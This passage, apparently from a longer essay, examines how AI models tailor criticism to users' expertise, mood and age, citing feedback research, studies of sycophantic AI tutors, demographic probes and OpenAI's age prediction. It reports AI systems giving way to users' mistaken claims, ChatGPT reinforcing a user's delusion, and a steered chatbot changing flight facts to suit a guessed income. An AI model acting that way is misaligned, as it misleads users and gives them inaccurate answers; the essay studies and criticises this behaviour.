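An assistant may be able to get most of the benefit without guessing who is an expert. Kalyuga notes that surplus explanation does the most harm when knowledgeable readers can't avoid it. In one set of experiments, schoolchildren understood a text better with definitions printed directly above the hard words, while university students did better with a separate glossary. So the assistant could put "The rent is missing, so the café loses 500 a month" first and the calculation underneath, where the accountant can skip it. If the assistant has to guess, it should err towards explaining, since reading an unnecessary subtraction would take the accountant a few seconds, but the founder could lose a lease if a necessary one were missing.

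Closer tailoring may not add much. An influential 1978 experiment suggested that children learn more when a tutor fits each bit of help to how the child is doing. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *What it takes to tutor*, using a plan they had registered in advance. Their tutors followed the method about as accurately as the original ones, but the children did no better on their own afterwards. This is a reason for caution about the idea that responding to what people do works better than sorting them into types, even though it looked promising in the counselling research.

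### Do experts want harsher criticism?

The best-known evidence on criticism comes from *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* (Finkelstein and Fishbach, 2011). Finkelstein and Fishbach asked 87 American students of French how much they would like an instructor who stressed their strengths and one who stressed their mistakes and how to fix them. On a seven-point scale, advanced students rated the critical instructor 5.45 and the encouraging one 4.25. Beginners rated them 4.92 and 4.96.

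So the beginners had no real preference, but *Two Myths about Feedback (and Why the Myths are Wrong)* (2016), a guest post about the research for The Learning Scientists, reports that they "overwhelmingly preferred" the encouraging instructor. A designer who had read only the post might conclude that the founder wants to hear about the menu.

In another of the studies, 81 students listed what they did for the environment and chose to hear about either their effective or their ineffective actions. Among members of environmental groups, 92% chose the ineffective ones, but so did 74% of the other students. Two weeks later, everyone received prewritten praise or criticism of their recycling, regardless of what they had chosen. They then said how much they would give to Greenpeace if they won a $25 lottery. The group members offered an average of $8.53 after criticism and $2.92 after praise, while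 the other students offered $1.24 after criticism and $8.31 after praise.

These are big differences for a group this size, and I would expect a larger study to find smaller ones.

Feeling like an expert seems to be enough to make people more interested in hearing how they could improve. In a study of nail care, Finkelstein and Fishbach asked 73 women how often they had a manicure. Some chose from answers that started at "less than twice a month", which made them feel like novices, and others from answers that started at "less than once every 2 years", which made them feel experienced. The two groups had manicures about equally often. All the women who felt experienced chose to hear how they could improve, compared with 74% of those who felt like novices. In a typing task, people counted as experts after about seven minutes of copying German. An assistant can't tell from a word like "accruals"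 whether a user feels like an expert, because a person can use the vocabulary and still feel like a beginner.

None of this research tested bluntness. The criticism was mild and constructive, such as advice to watch one's finger placement. The experts wanted more information about their mistakes, which is a reason to tell the accountant about small faults too. But they might have disliked blunt wording such as "This forecast is wrong" as much as anyone.

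The studies also treat greater effort as success, whether that means donating more, typing faster or paying more for a manicure. Finkelstein and Fishbach propose that beginners use feedback to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, while experts use it to judge whether they are doing enough. But the founder's goal may not be worth pursuing. If the café can't cover its rent, losing some enthusiasm is sensible, and praise that keeps the founder going could cost the founder a lot of money.

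### Criticism with high standards

Teachers have a better-tested way to make criticism easier to use, called wise feedback. The teacher criticises the work fully, explains that the criticism reflects high standards, and says the student can meet them.

Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross published the first experiments in 1999, looking at how a white mentor could criticise a Black student's work without the student suspecting prejudice. Glessmer (2023), in *Currently reading Cohen, Steele & Ross (1999) “The mentor’s dilemma”*, explains that students wrote an essay, and the researchers attached each student's photograph so that the student knew the reviewer could see their race. A week later, the student received handwritten criticism. Black students who got the wise version thought the reviewer less biased and felt more motivated. White students responded much the same to every version.

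Praising the essay before criticising it did not improve Black students' responses compared with criticism alone. Mentioning high standards without assuring the students that they could meet them wasn't enough to raise their motivation either.

Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested the idea in a real school. Forty-four seventh-graders, half of them Black and half white, wrote essays about a hero, and their teachers marked them critically as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting to each essay. One explained the comments with "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said only that the comments were there to provide feedback. Among Black pupils, 64% revised their essay after the first note and 27% after the second. Among white pupils, the figures were 82% and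 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each group had only 11 pupils, so 64% and 27% represent seven pupils and three pupils. By a simple test on those counts, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five, and the published result is significant only after adjusting for factors such as first-draft scores. A second experiment, with 44 new pupils who all had to revise, is more convincing. Black pupils who got the wise note scored 11.9 out of 15 on the final draft, compared with 9.5 for Black pupils who didn't. Among pupils of both races, those who got the note made more than twice as many of the corrections their teachers had suggested as those who didn't.

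*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) tested the same kind of message on 94 undergraduates and did not reproduce the benefit. Those students already trusted their instructors, so there may have been little mistrust to remove. That fits the theory, since the wise note had mainly helped the Black pupils who trusted their school least, but it also means the method may do nothing for many people.

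Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* that teachers may soften or withhold criticism from students in groups that face negative stereotypes, which deprives those students of the chance to improve. An assistant that softened its criticism of everyone who sounded uneducated would make the same mistake.

Wise feedback is attractive for an assistant because it leaves the criticism intact and doesn't require sorting users. In the trials, the extra sentence didn't harm students who didn't need it. But the assurance has to be believable. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with B and C averages, because a failing pupil might have found the note insincere. An assistant that has read one café plan also knows less about the founder than a teacher knows about a pupil after seeing months of their work. It could honestly tell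 the founder, "You've costed the staff and stock carefully, and the rent needs the same treatment," but it has no grounds for saying it knows the café will succeed.

### Deferring to people who claim to know

Suppose the accountant answers, "I've done this for twenty years. The rent is fine." There may be a good reason, such as a landlord who is waiving the rent for a year. The accountant's experience makes a good reason more likely, but the assistant still doesn't know what it is. It could reply, "Is the landlord waiving the rent? If so, 1,500 is right. If not, the café loses 500." The assistant should give the founder the same reply, because a beginner can also know about a rent-free year.

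An assistant should give weight to an expert's word when the expert has information or judgement that the assistant lacks, but almost none on simple arithmetic, such as whether 4,000 minus 4,500 is a loss.

Most current evidence on how assistants handle such claims comes from tests of tutoring. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested older OpenAI models. When a student suggested an answer, GPT-4.1 kept its original answer 92% of the time, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano did so 78% of the time.

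Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, went further by varying how the student pressed for agreement. They used AI models to write 360 common misconceptions in six school and university subjects. In each conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor answered, the student pressed for agreement, and the tutor answered again. They scored only the tutor's second answer. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 4,529 usable replies.

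| Kind of pressure | How it might sound for the café | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "My course notes say the profit is 1,500." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Emotion | "Please don't tell me I'm wrong." | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced jargon | "Future rent is a sunk cost, so it doesn't count." | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Overall, both models gave way in about 14% of replies. How confident the student sounded made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave way. Claude gave way to jargon most often when the student was tentative (27% of the time), so sounding like a confident expert wasn't what made it give way.

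The 14% is probably too low by the researchers' own standard. Both tested models also scored every reply, and the Kasnecis settled the disagreements themselves. GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies. The Kasnecis also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and reclassified 10 as sycophantic. If that proportion held for all the replies both models passed, the overall rate would be about 23%.

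However, the test can't show how much of this the pressure caused, because nobody scored the tutor's first answer. A model that was wrong from the start would count as having given way. The students were artificial, both models are now old, and the study didn't measure whether anyone learned less. The authority was usually a teacher or a set of notes, so the results provide little evidence about users who claim to be experts.

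Kasneci and Kasneci accept the objection that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher, for example on notation. They count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or seriously blurs the error, not for being warm or cautious. Their university, TUM, advises protecting "the learner's confidence without protecting the misconception" in its summary, *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026).

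A bigger problem is that the student in these tests is always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its position would get a perfect score. A fair test of deference would include students who push back because they are right.

### Would beginners gain from a more agreeable assistant?

LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at MIT are testing whether some sycophancy helps some people. They distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, where the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They suggest that people with little confidence or expertise may benefit from relying more on a sycophantic assistant. LaMontagne gives no results yet, but simple arithmetic shows when the idea could work.

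Let $u$ be the user's estimate, $t$ the correct figure, $s$ how far the assistant shifts its answer towards the user (0 for not at all, 1 for complete agreement), and $w$ the weight the user gives that answer. If the user averages the two, the remaining error is

$$(u-t)\,[1-w(1-s)]$$

Someone who expects a profit of 1,500 when the truth is a loss of 500, and who gives an honest answer a weight of only 0.3, will end up expecting a profit of 900. If the assistant instead says 500, halfway between their estimate and the truth, they will end up closer to the truth only if they give that answer a weight above 0.6. Softening the figure could therefore help a stubborn person, but only if it more than doubles the weight they give the answer.

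Numerical sycophancy can only harm a trusting beginner. With a weight of 0.8, the honest answer leaves them expecting a loss of 100. If the assistant says 500 and they believe it completely, they expect a profit of 500 and may sign the lease. The people the MIT group thinks might benefit from numerical sycophancy are therefore the worst candidates for it, unless they are also unusually distrustful.

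The case for verbal sycophancy is better, because it might increase trust without changing the figure. LaMontagne mentions giving more of it to unconfident new employees and less to an experienced manager. It would help only if the assistant is right, since greater trust in a wrong answer makes things worse, and a beginner is less able to notice the error. The calculation also leaves out reasons, which are the most useful thing an assistant can offer. Someone who sees the rent subtracted can check the loss without having to trust the assistant much.

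### A physician outside their specialty

A psychiatrist asks an assistant to tidy up a patient's medication list, which includes methotrexate, 15 mg daily, for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with that condition take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The psychiatrist hasn't asked the assistant to check the list, but the error is easily serious enough to point out.

The assistant should open with the dosing error: "Methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis is weekly, not daily. Daily dosing can be fatal. Please check the prescription and what the patient has been taking before using this list." The warning is blunt because the error is dangerous, and a patient's daughter typing up the same list should get an equally direct one. The assistant should also tell her that her father shouldn't take another dose before speaking to a pharmacist or doctor, and that he needs urgent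 medical advice if he has been taking it daily.

How much the assistant should explain is less obvious. Kalyuga defines expertise as fluency in a specific class of tasks, and by that definition a psychiatrist may be an expert on antidepressants but nearly a beginner on methotrexate. The assistant can use medical terms without defining them, but it shouldn't assume that the psychiatrist knows how methotrexate is normally given.

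If the psychiatrist replies, "I'm a doctor, and daily is correct", the assistant has learned very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it was 95% sure of the error, and that doctors outside the field are three times as likely to insist on a dose when it is right as when it is wrong. Its confidence should fall only to about 86%, which is still high enough to hold firm when the dose could be fatal. The psychiatrist might also point out that some cancer treatments do give methotrexate on several days in a row. But this patient has arthritis, so the point is misplaced, like the jargon in the tutoring study. The assistant should agree about the cancer treatments, repeat the warning, and suggest calling a pharmacist.

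### A beginner who is right

A fifteen-year-old tells an assistant that her textbook is wrong about how wings work. According to the book, air passing over the curved top has further to go, so it must speed up to meet the air from underneath at the back of the wing. She says that nothing makes the two streams meet, and that planes can fly upside down.

She is right. The air over the top of a lifting wing generally reaches the back first. But the textbook version is so common that an assistant could easily assume she has the misconception, especially since her age, her inexperience and the book's authority all make her seem mistaken. An assistant trained only to resist pushback might give her a wrong correction, kindly but firmly.

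The assistant can avoid this by judging her argument before considering who is making it. It should then agree without hedging and add what she has missed: the air on top does speed up, but for other reasons, and the wing gets its lift by pushing air downwards. It might also mention that her exam could expect the textbook's answer, even though that answer is wrong.

The assistant's task is much harder when a beginner disagrees with specialists. Most such ideas are wrong, and an assistant that calls each one a breakthrough risks convincing the user of a false discovery, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. But a few are right, and the assistant often can't tell which. It can say that it thinks the idea is probably wrong, give the strongest evidence against it, and describe a result that would change its mind. A professor with the same idea should hear the same objection, perhaps with fewer definitions.

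## How well a user's state can be inferred, and when to act on the guess

An assistant has to know that it is talking to a professor before it can adjust by giving fewer definitions. Sometimes the user has said so, and otherwise the assistant has to guess. It also has to guess whether a user is grieving or manic, and how old they are, if the user hasn't said.

Models are good at inferring the state of invented users whose messages keep hinting at who they are, but much worse at inferring the state of real people. For rare conditions such as psychosis, even a very accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Such an unreliable guess can still justify a gentle question, but it rarely justifies keeping quiet about a problem.

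### Reading a user from a model's internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before choosing its next word. A probe is a small formula that researchers train to read something off those numbers, such as whether the user is a child. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for Llama-2-Chat, a model that is now very old, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each category, such as "child", the probe calculates

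$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of 5,120 numbers at one point in the text, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. Then $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. With only two numbers, 2 and −1, and weights of 1 and 0.5, the total would be 1.5 and the probability 82%. Training adjusts the weights until the probe gives high probabilities for conversations with children and low ones for the rest. To get numbers related to the user, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the last message and read the numbers at its final word.

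They also needed conversations with users whose details they knew, but had no suitable collection, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate one. For a male user, for example, they requested a conversation that "reflects this user's gender". The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on generated conversations not used to train them.

Chen and colleagues could also change the chatbot's replies by shifting its internal numbers towards one group of users. When they asked how to get to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted the numbers towards those for a poorer user, it said there were no direct flights. An assistant that did this by itself would be changing the facts it gives to suit its guess about the user.

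The researchers took the rise in accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes weren't just detecting the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a simple classifier on short runs of text from the same conversations, without the model's internal numbers. It scored 92 to 98%, about as well as the probes. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its score dropped to 76 to 90%, so some of its success probably came from patterns specific to one model's writing.

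Garg concludes that the probe scores can't show whether the model has an internal representation of its user. The Hawaii result is some evidence that the model can use such a representation, but pushing a model towards "poor" might change its flight advice even if it had never formed one.

The bigger problem for someone designing an assistant is that both methods were tested on an easy task. A role-played seventy-year-old is likely to bring up retirement and grandchildren, while a real one may just want help with a spreadsheet.

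### Guessing from real conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues gave 7,481 real conversations to Kimi K2.6, then a frontier model. The conversations came from a collection in which people from 75 countries had talked to chatbots and reported their own details. Kimi had to pick one option for each of seven user attributes. The scores below are in effect the percentage it got right.

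| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi scored higher on only two attributes than it would have by always guessing the most common group. On education, it did no better than random guessing, which would score 33.3. It also guessed too often that people were male, aged 18 to 34 and native speakers of English.

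Kimi's guesses still contained some information, since they clearly beat random picking on every attribute except education. Always guessing the most common group can be right more often, but it doesn't help a designer identify which users are different. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning and supplied one conversation per guess, so a newer model with months of stored history could well do better. Probes on two smaller models also did poorly, with best scores of around 70 when choosing between two equally common groups, where random guessing would score 50.

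The same study shows that a conversation can change a model's advice even when the model makes no guess about the user. The researchers added the same questions about salary, law, medicine, benefits and politics to the end of thousands of conversations. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between conversations. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged about $360. Topic predicted the advice better than demographics did. For example, Llama recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after talk of budgets or job-hunting.

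So a founder who had asked about cheap flights an hour earlier might get a more cautious reply about the café than one who hadn't. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions. Forbidding the assistant to guess isn't enough, so a developer who wants everyone to get the same verdict will have to test for it.

Models can also make guesses that contradict what the user has told them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 scripted conversations with three small models. In some, the user stated their age, gender, race or social class and then discussed food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to a different group. For example, a user might say he was a man and then ask about clothing design. Stereotypes led all three models to make assumptions about gender that contradicted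 what the user had stated, and the same happened with some other groups. The scripts were deliberately full of stereotypes, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The researchers could correct the error by pushing the model's internal numbers back towards the stated identity. A simpler precaution is to store what users have said about themselves separately from what the assistant has guessed, and to rely on users' own statements when the two conflict. For example, if a user has said she is an accountant, a question about knitting shouldn't lead the assistant to start explaining accruals to her as it would to a beginner.

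### Distress, psychosis and expertise

Whether a user is delusional matters more here than their gender or religion. The studies of delusions covered earlier suggest that models vary widely in how soon they detect a problem, from the third day of one scripted month to never.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026) is a broader test that used more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it.

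A missing referral doesn't prove that ChatGPT missed the distress, since it may have recognised the problem and responded badly. ChatGPT's alerts to parents showed a similar gap. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the same tests and reports that testers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour on accounts linked to a parent without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. Some caution about alerting parents makes sense, because a false alarm could violate a teenager's privacy or start a serious row at home. That caution is much harder to defend when the teenager has just written about making a plan to end her life.

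Expertise may be even harder to guess from a conversation. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check their invented users, it couldn't tell a user's level of education unless the conversation stated it, even though the conversations were supposed to reflect that level. Education is also a poor guide to expertise in a particular task, as the psychiatrist with the methotrexate list shows. What the person has just written about the task is probably better evidence. For example, someone who correctly adjusts a forecast for accruals knows at least that much accounting, whatever their degree.

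### Most alarms about a rare state are false

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

These tiny percentages still represent many people. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Echo Chamber of One* that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time was about 560,000 people. They caution that the figures come from the company and have not been validated by outsiders.

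Suppose a detector flags 95% of the people who are in the state (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of those who aren't (its specificity). Both figures are illustrative and may be generous. In a million users, 700 show the signs, and the detector flags 665 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,300, which is 49,965 people.

| How common the state is | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are correct |
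|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 95% | 95% | 665 | 49,965 | 1.3% |
| 0.07% | 95% | 99% | 665 | 9,993 | 6.2% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |

With the first detector, almost 99 out of 100 flagged users are not in the state. Cutting the false alarms by four-fifths still leaves about 15 for every correct flag. A much larger share of the same detector's flags are correct when one user in ten is in the state, as might be true of beginners at something. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

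Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge such a detector, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.93% of users but miss all 700 it should flag.

The calculation starts with a user the assistant knows nothing about, and some messages are much stronger evidence than a typical flag. If a message is 2,000 times likelier to come from someone in the state than from anyone else, it raises the probability that the user is in that state from 0.07% to about 58%. A calm, detailed account of how newscasters pass on the user's thoughts might be evidence that strong. Excitement about a café at two in the morning is much weaker evidence.

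The 0.07% may itself include false alarms, because OpenAI had to detect the signs in order to count them. A detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000 would produce a rate of about 0.05% from false alarms alone. OpenAI may have corrected for this, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal. But if false alarms make up much of the 0.07%, the state is rarer than assumed in the table, and an even smaller share of flags is correct.

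### When a guess is good enough

An assistant can be right to act on a guess about a user's state even when it is only 6% sure, if acting on a wrong guess would do far less harm than ignoring a correct one.

Let $p$ be the probability that the user really is in the state. $L_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of adapting to someone who isn't in it, and $L_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of failing to adapt to someone who is. Adapting has an expected cost of $(1-p)L_{\text{false}}$, and not adapting has an expected cost of $p\,L_{\text{miss}}$. Adapting is better when

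$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{false}}<p\,L_{\text{miss}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}}+L_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The first detector's flags are correct only 1.3% of the time, which is too low to justify acting. Flags from the detector with 99% specificity are correct about 6% of the time, so acting on them is justified even though most are false alarms.

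The threshold belongs to a particular change in the reply, so one guess about a user can justify some changes and not others. With invented costs:

| Change to the reply | Guess it depends on | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest sleeping before booking the flight to Iceland | The user is manic | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Refuse to list any flights | The user is manic | 10 | 5 | 67% |
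| Let the claim about newscasters pass without comment | The user is writing fiction | 50 | 1 | 98% |

Refusing to list flights has a low cost of a miss because the user can easily find them elsewhere.

The bottom row shows why withholding an objection needs strong evidence. Objecting to a novelist's character briefly annoys the novelist, but if the assistant mistakes a deluded person for a novelist and stays quiet, it leaves the delusion unchallenged. The same reasoning applies to leaving out the methotrexate warning because the user sounds like a doctor who must already know it.

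The formula assumes that the change would be right if the guess were right. When that assumption is false, no amount of evidence about the user's state justifies the change. For example, the assistant shouldn't hide the missing rent from the bereaved person, however certain it is about the bereavement.

Some changes have so little downside that the assistant can make them for everyone without guessing the user's state, such as stating the loss in the first line of the reply or declining to endorse a delusion.

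A change made for everyone must still place very little burden on users who don't need it. If it helps only people with signs of psychosis or mania, it is worth making for everyone only when a miss is more than about 1,400 times worse than a false alarm, because there are about that many unaffected users for each affected one. Putting a crisis number at the end of every café plan would probably fail this test, because people would soon stop noticing it, including some who later needed it.

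### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up harms without accounting for who bears them. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of unaffected users every week. If the errors are random, each person gets two or three false flags a year and probably isn't bothered by them. If the errors always fall on the same 5%, the total is the same, but those people get a reply expressing concern every week and everyone else gets none.

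The second pattern is more likely because people have lasting habits. If a nurse on night shifts writes short, agitated messages at four in the morning, a badly designed detector will flag her as distressed every time she comes off work. Kimi, which tends to classify users as native speakers, would also keep misclassifying the same non-native speakers. A developer can check for this pattern by counting false alarms per person as well as in total, and by seeing whether they cluster in particular groups.

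Who sets the loss values also matters. Au Yeung and colleagues mention a December 2025 letter in which US attorneys general pressed AI companies to act on "sycophantic and delusional" output. An adult whom an assistant has patronised for a month is unlikely to get similar official support. A company that hears mainly about its misses will tend to overestimate $L_{\text{miss}}$, and so adapt to people on very little evidence.

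Even when the assistant guesses the user's state correctly, the best reply may be unclear. Clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. If the adapted reply is no better than the ordinary one, $L_{\text{miss}}$ is zero and the assistant shouldn't adapt.

The formula also requires a calibrated probability. When a model rates users as 90% likely to be distressed, it may be right about only half of them, or a tenth. Developers can only check this by comparing the model's estimates with users' actual states, but strangers' mental health is hard to determine, and the law may not let a company infer it.

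### Asking, settings and visible guesses

The rule also treats adapting and not adapting as the only options, but an assistant can often ask a question, which works as a second test. Suppose a flag has raised the probability of mania to 1.3%, and the assistant asks how the user has been sleeping. If the user gives an answer that is 20 times as common among people in a manic state as among others, the probability rises to about 21%. Most users the detector flagged wrongly will say they slept fine, and the assistant can carry on as usual.

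Asking works best for things that users know about themselves and have no reason to hide. The assistant will learn more about the founder by asking "Have you done a budget before?" than from the vocabulary of the plan. Asking works less well when a user's condition affects their judgement of it. Someone who is elated may answer that they have never felt better and don't need sleep, though that answer is informative too.

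Users could also choose a setting once, such as "be blunt" or "check my figures strictly". In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) explore extreme versions, in which the assistant is deliberately rude, dismissive or confrontational. They argue that some people might benefit from this in some situations, for example by using harsh criticism to strengthen an idea. One of the three still regularly uses a prompt called "Debbie Downer", which attacks every idea the user submits.

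Cai and colleagues say users of a harsh system should opt in after a thorough briefing, control how harsh it is, and have an emergency stop at all times. Designers should also let users report whether they are in a fit state to use it, even if the system measures this automatically. Participants in the researchers' workshop imagined systems that would judge a person's mood from social media or monitor the brain to pick the moment for bad news. The researchers doubt that such data can measure what someone is experiencing. They also accept that people can be harmed by something they agreed to.

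Most of these safeguards are for hostility, which the café founder doesn't need. Even a user who opts into harshness hasn't agreed to bad advice. In one of the researchers' trials, a Llama-2 model told its user that giving up smoking was a stupid idea, which was rude and also terrible advice.

Other users may choose "encouragement only", so the common minimum should apply whatever the setting. A more promising option is for users to write an instruction while they are well, such as "If I tell you I've stopped sleeping, try to slow me down." The assistant would then be acting on the user's own judgement, and would only need to notice a fact the user had told it to watch for.

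A third approach is to show the user the assistant's guess. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that displayed the chatbot's apparent estimate of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the chat, each with a percentage. Users could overrule an estimate by setting it to 0 or 100%, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer. Nineteen people tried it and liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies and gave them a greater sense of control. Sixteen of them were students or researchers, so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

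A display like this would have exposed the Hawaii problem, since the user could change one setting and see the direct flights disappear. But it can only show what its designers thought to measure. It would have missed the effect of luxury travel on salary advice, because that involved no guess about the user. It might also do harm when the state is more sensitive. A bar reading "mania: 6%" could frighten a healthy person, and it would seem to confirm the fears of someone who already thinks the machine is watching them. For distress, it is probably better for the assistant to put its guess into words, such as "You sound worn out, though I may have that wrong."

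### OpenAI's age prediction

ChatGPT already sorts its users by inferred age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek people and help offline, be open about what to expect, and treat "teens like teens", without condescending to them or treating them as adults. OpenAI also said it would default to the under-18 experience when it wasn't confident of someone's age.

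OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout of the predictor in January. It uses signals such as how long an account has existed, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a fuller version for teenagers. ChatGPT automatically places users in this version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17.

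The change mostly concerns content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and extreme dieting, but it also affects how much ChatGPT challenges users. When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut through homework, ChatGPT can steer them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions. This requires guessing both that the user is a teenager and that they want a shortcut, and both guesses could be wrong for a 25-year-old checking an algebra problem. Nothing in the principles suggests softening facts for teenagers, so the fifteen-year-old with the argument about wings should still hear that she is right.

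Defaulting to the teenage version when in doubt sets a low threshold for treating someone as a teenager. OpenAI evidently thinks treating a child as an adult is much worse than treating an adult as a child, which seems reasonable for sexual roleplay. A low threshold should produce many false alarms and few misses. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports adults stuck in the teenage version, some of whom felt proving their age would invade their privacy. But complaints can't show how common the error is, and neither the January announcement nor OpenAI's current help page gives an error rate.

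The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them for many days. Surprisingly, none switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

Fowler describes a tester "posing as a 13-year-old", and if the other testers were also adults, the predictor may have correctly classified their patterns of use as adult. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence. Neither point explains why a stated age of 13 had no effect, when OpenAI said in its announcement that it would. A system should give more weight to what users plainly say about themselves than to the times of day they are active.

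OpenAI has done better at telling users about the guess. According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, when an updated prediction moves a user into the teenage version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Users can see which category they are in under account settings. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once the user has verified their age. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at signup, which is sensible only because children have an obvious reason to lie about it.

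Users still have to give up some privacy to correct a mistaken age prediction. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Adults moved to the teenage version by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, but other users may not have the option. An adult who is unwilling to send Persona a selfie or identity document has to stay in the teenage version.

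Age is about the easiest case for this kind of system, because a user can correct a wrong guess with an identity document. A user whom an assistant wrongly takes to be manic has no such proof. If they say they are fine and explain why they were up all night, the assistant has little evidence to the contrary and should usually go back to treating them like any other user. This is safe only if its ordinary replies already mention practical risks, such as being unable to pay the rent.

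## Is it wrong to be franker with some people than with others?

An assistant could guess every user's state correctly and still treat some of them badly. Suppose it infers that one of the people with the café plan is grieving and leaves the rent out of its reply, but tells the accountant, who sent the same plan, that the café loses 500 a month. The grieving person could fairly ask why the accountant got a straight answer and they didn't.

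### The argument for equal honesty

This complaint rests on three premises:

1. Anyone who asks for an assessment is owed the assessor's real one.
2. What they are owed doesn't depend on traits the assessor has inferred about them.
3. An assessor who withholds or blurs a serious objection hasn't given the real assessment.

If all three are true, an assistant wrongs someone when it hides the missing rent from them because they seem fragile, even if it has never spoken to the accountant. An assistant that told all four people the café makes 1,500 would treat them equally but wrong every one of them. So the argument is mostly about honesty, and equality matters to it only because a guess about someone doesn't justify telling them less.

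An assistant shouldn't always give people an assessment when their words ask for one, because the words can be a poor guide to the request. A bride who asks how she looks on her way to the altar can't change her dress, and a widower who shares a poem about his wife may not want comments on the metre. But someone who asks "Is this plan sound?" before signing a lease wants to know. When it's unclear whether someone wants an assessment, as with the widower, the assistant can ask.

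A model's "real" assessment can mean the answer it gives when it has all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones. This doesn't assume that the model believes anything. For the café, the figures and the rent are enough, and any competent model will calculate a loss of 500.

The claim that inferred traits don't matter is plausible if it covers only traits that, like grief, change how welcome an answer is without changing which answer is correct. An ulcer does change the correct answer, because a person with an ulcer shouldn't fast and a healthy person often can. The elated person's two nights without sleep don't alter the café's accounts, but they are a reason to doubt a decision made today. The assistant can add that, but it still can't tell the person less about the rent.

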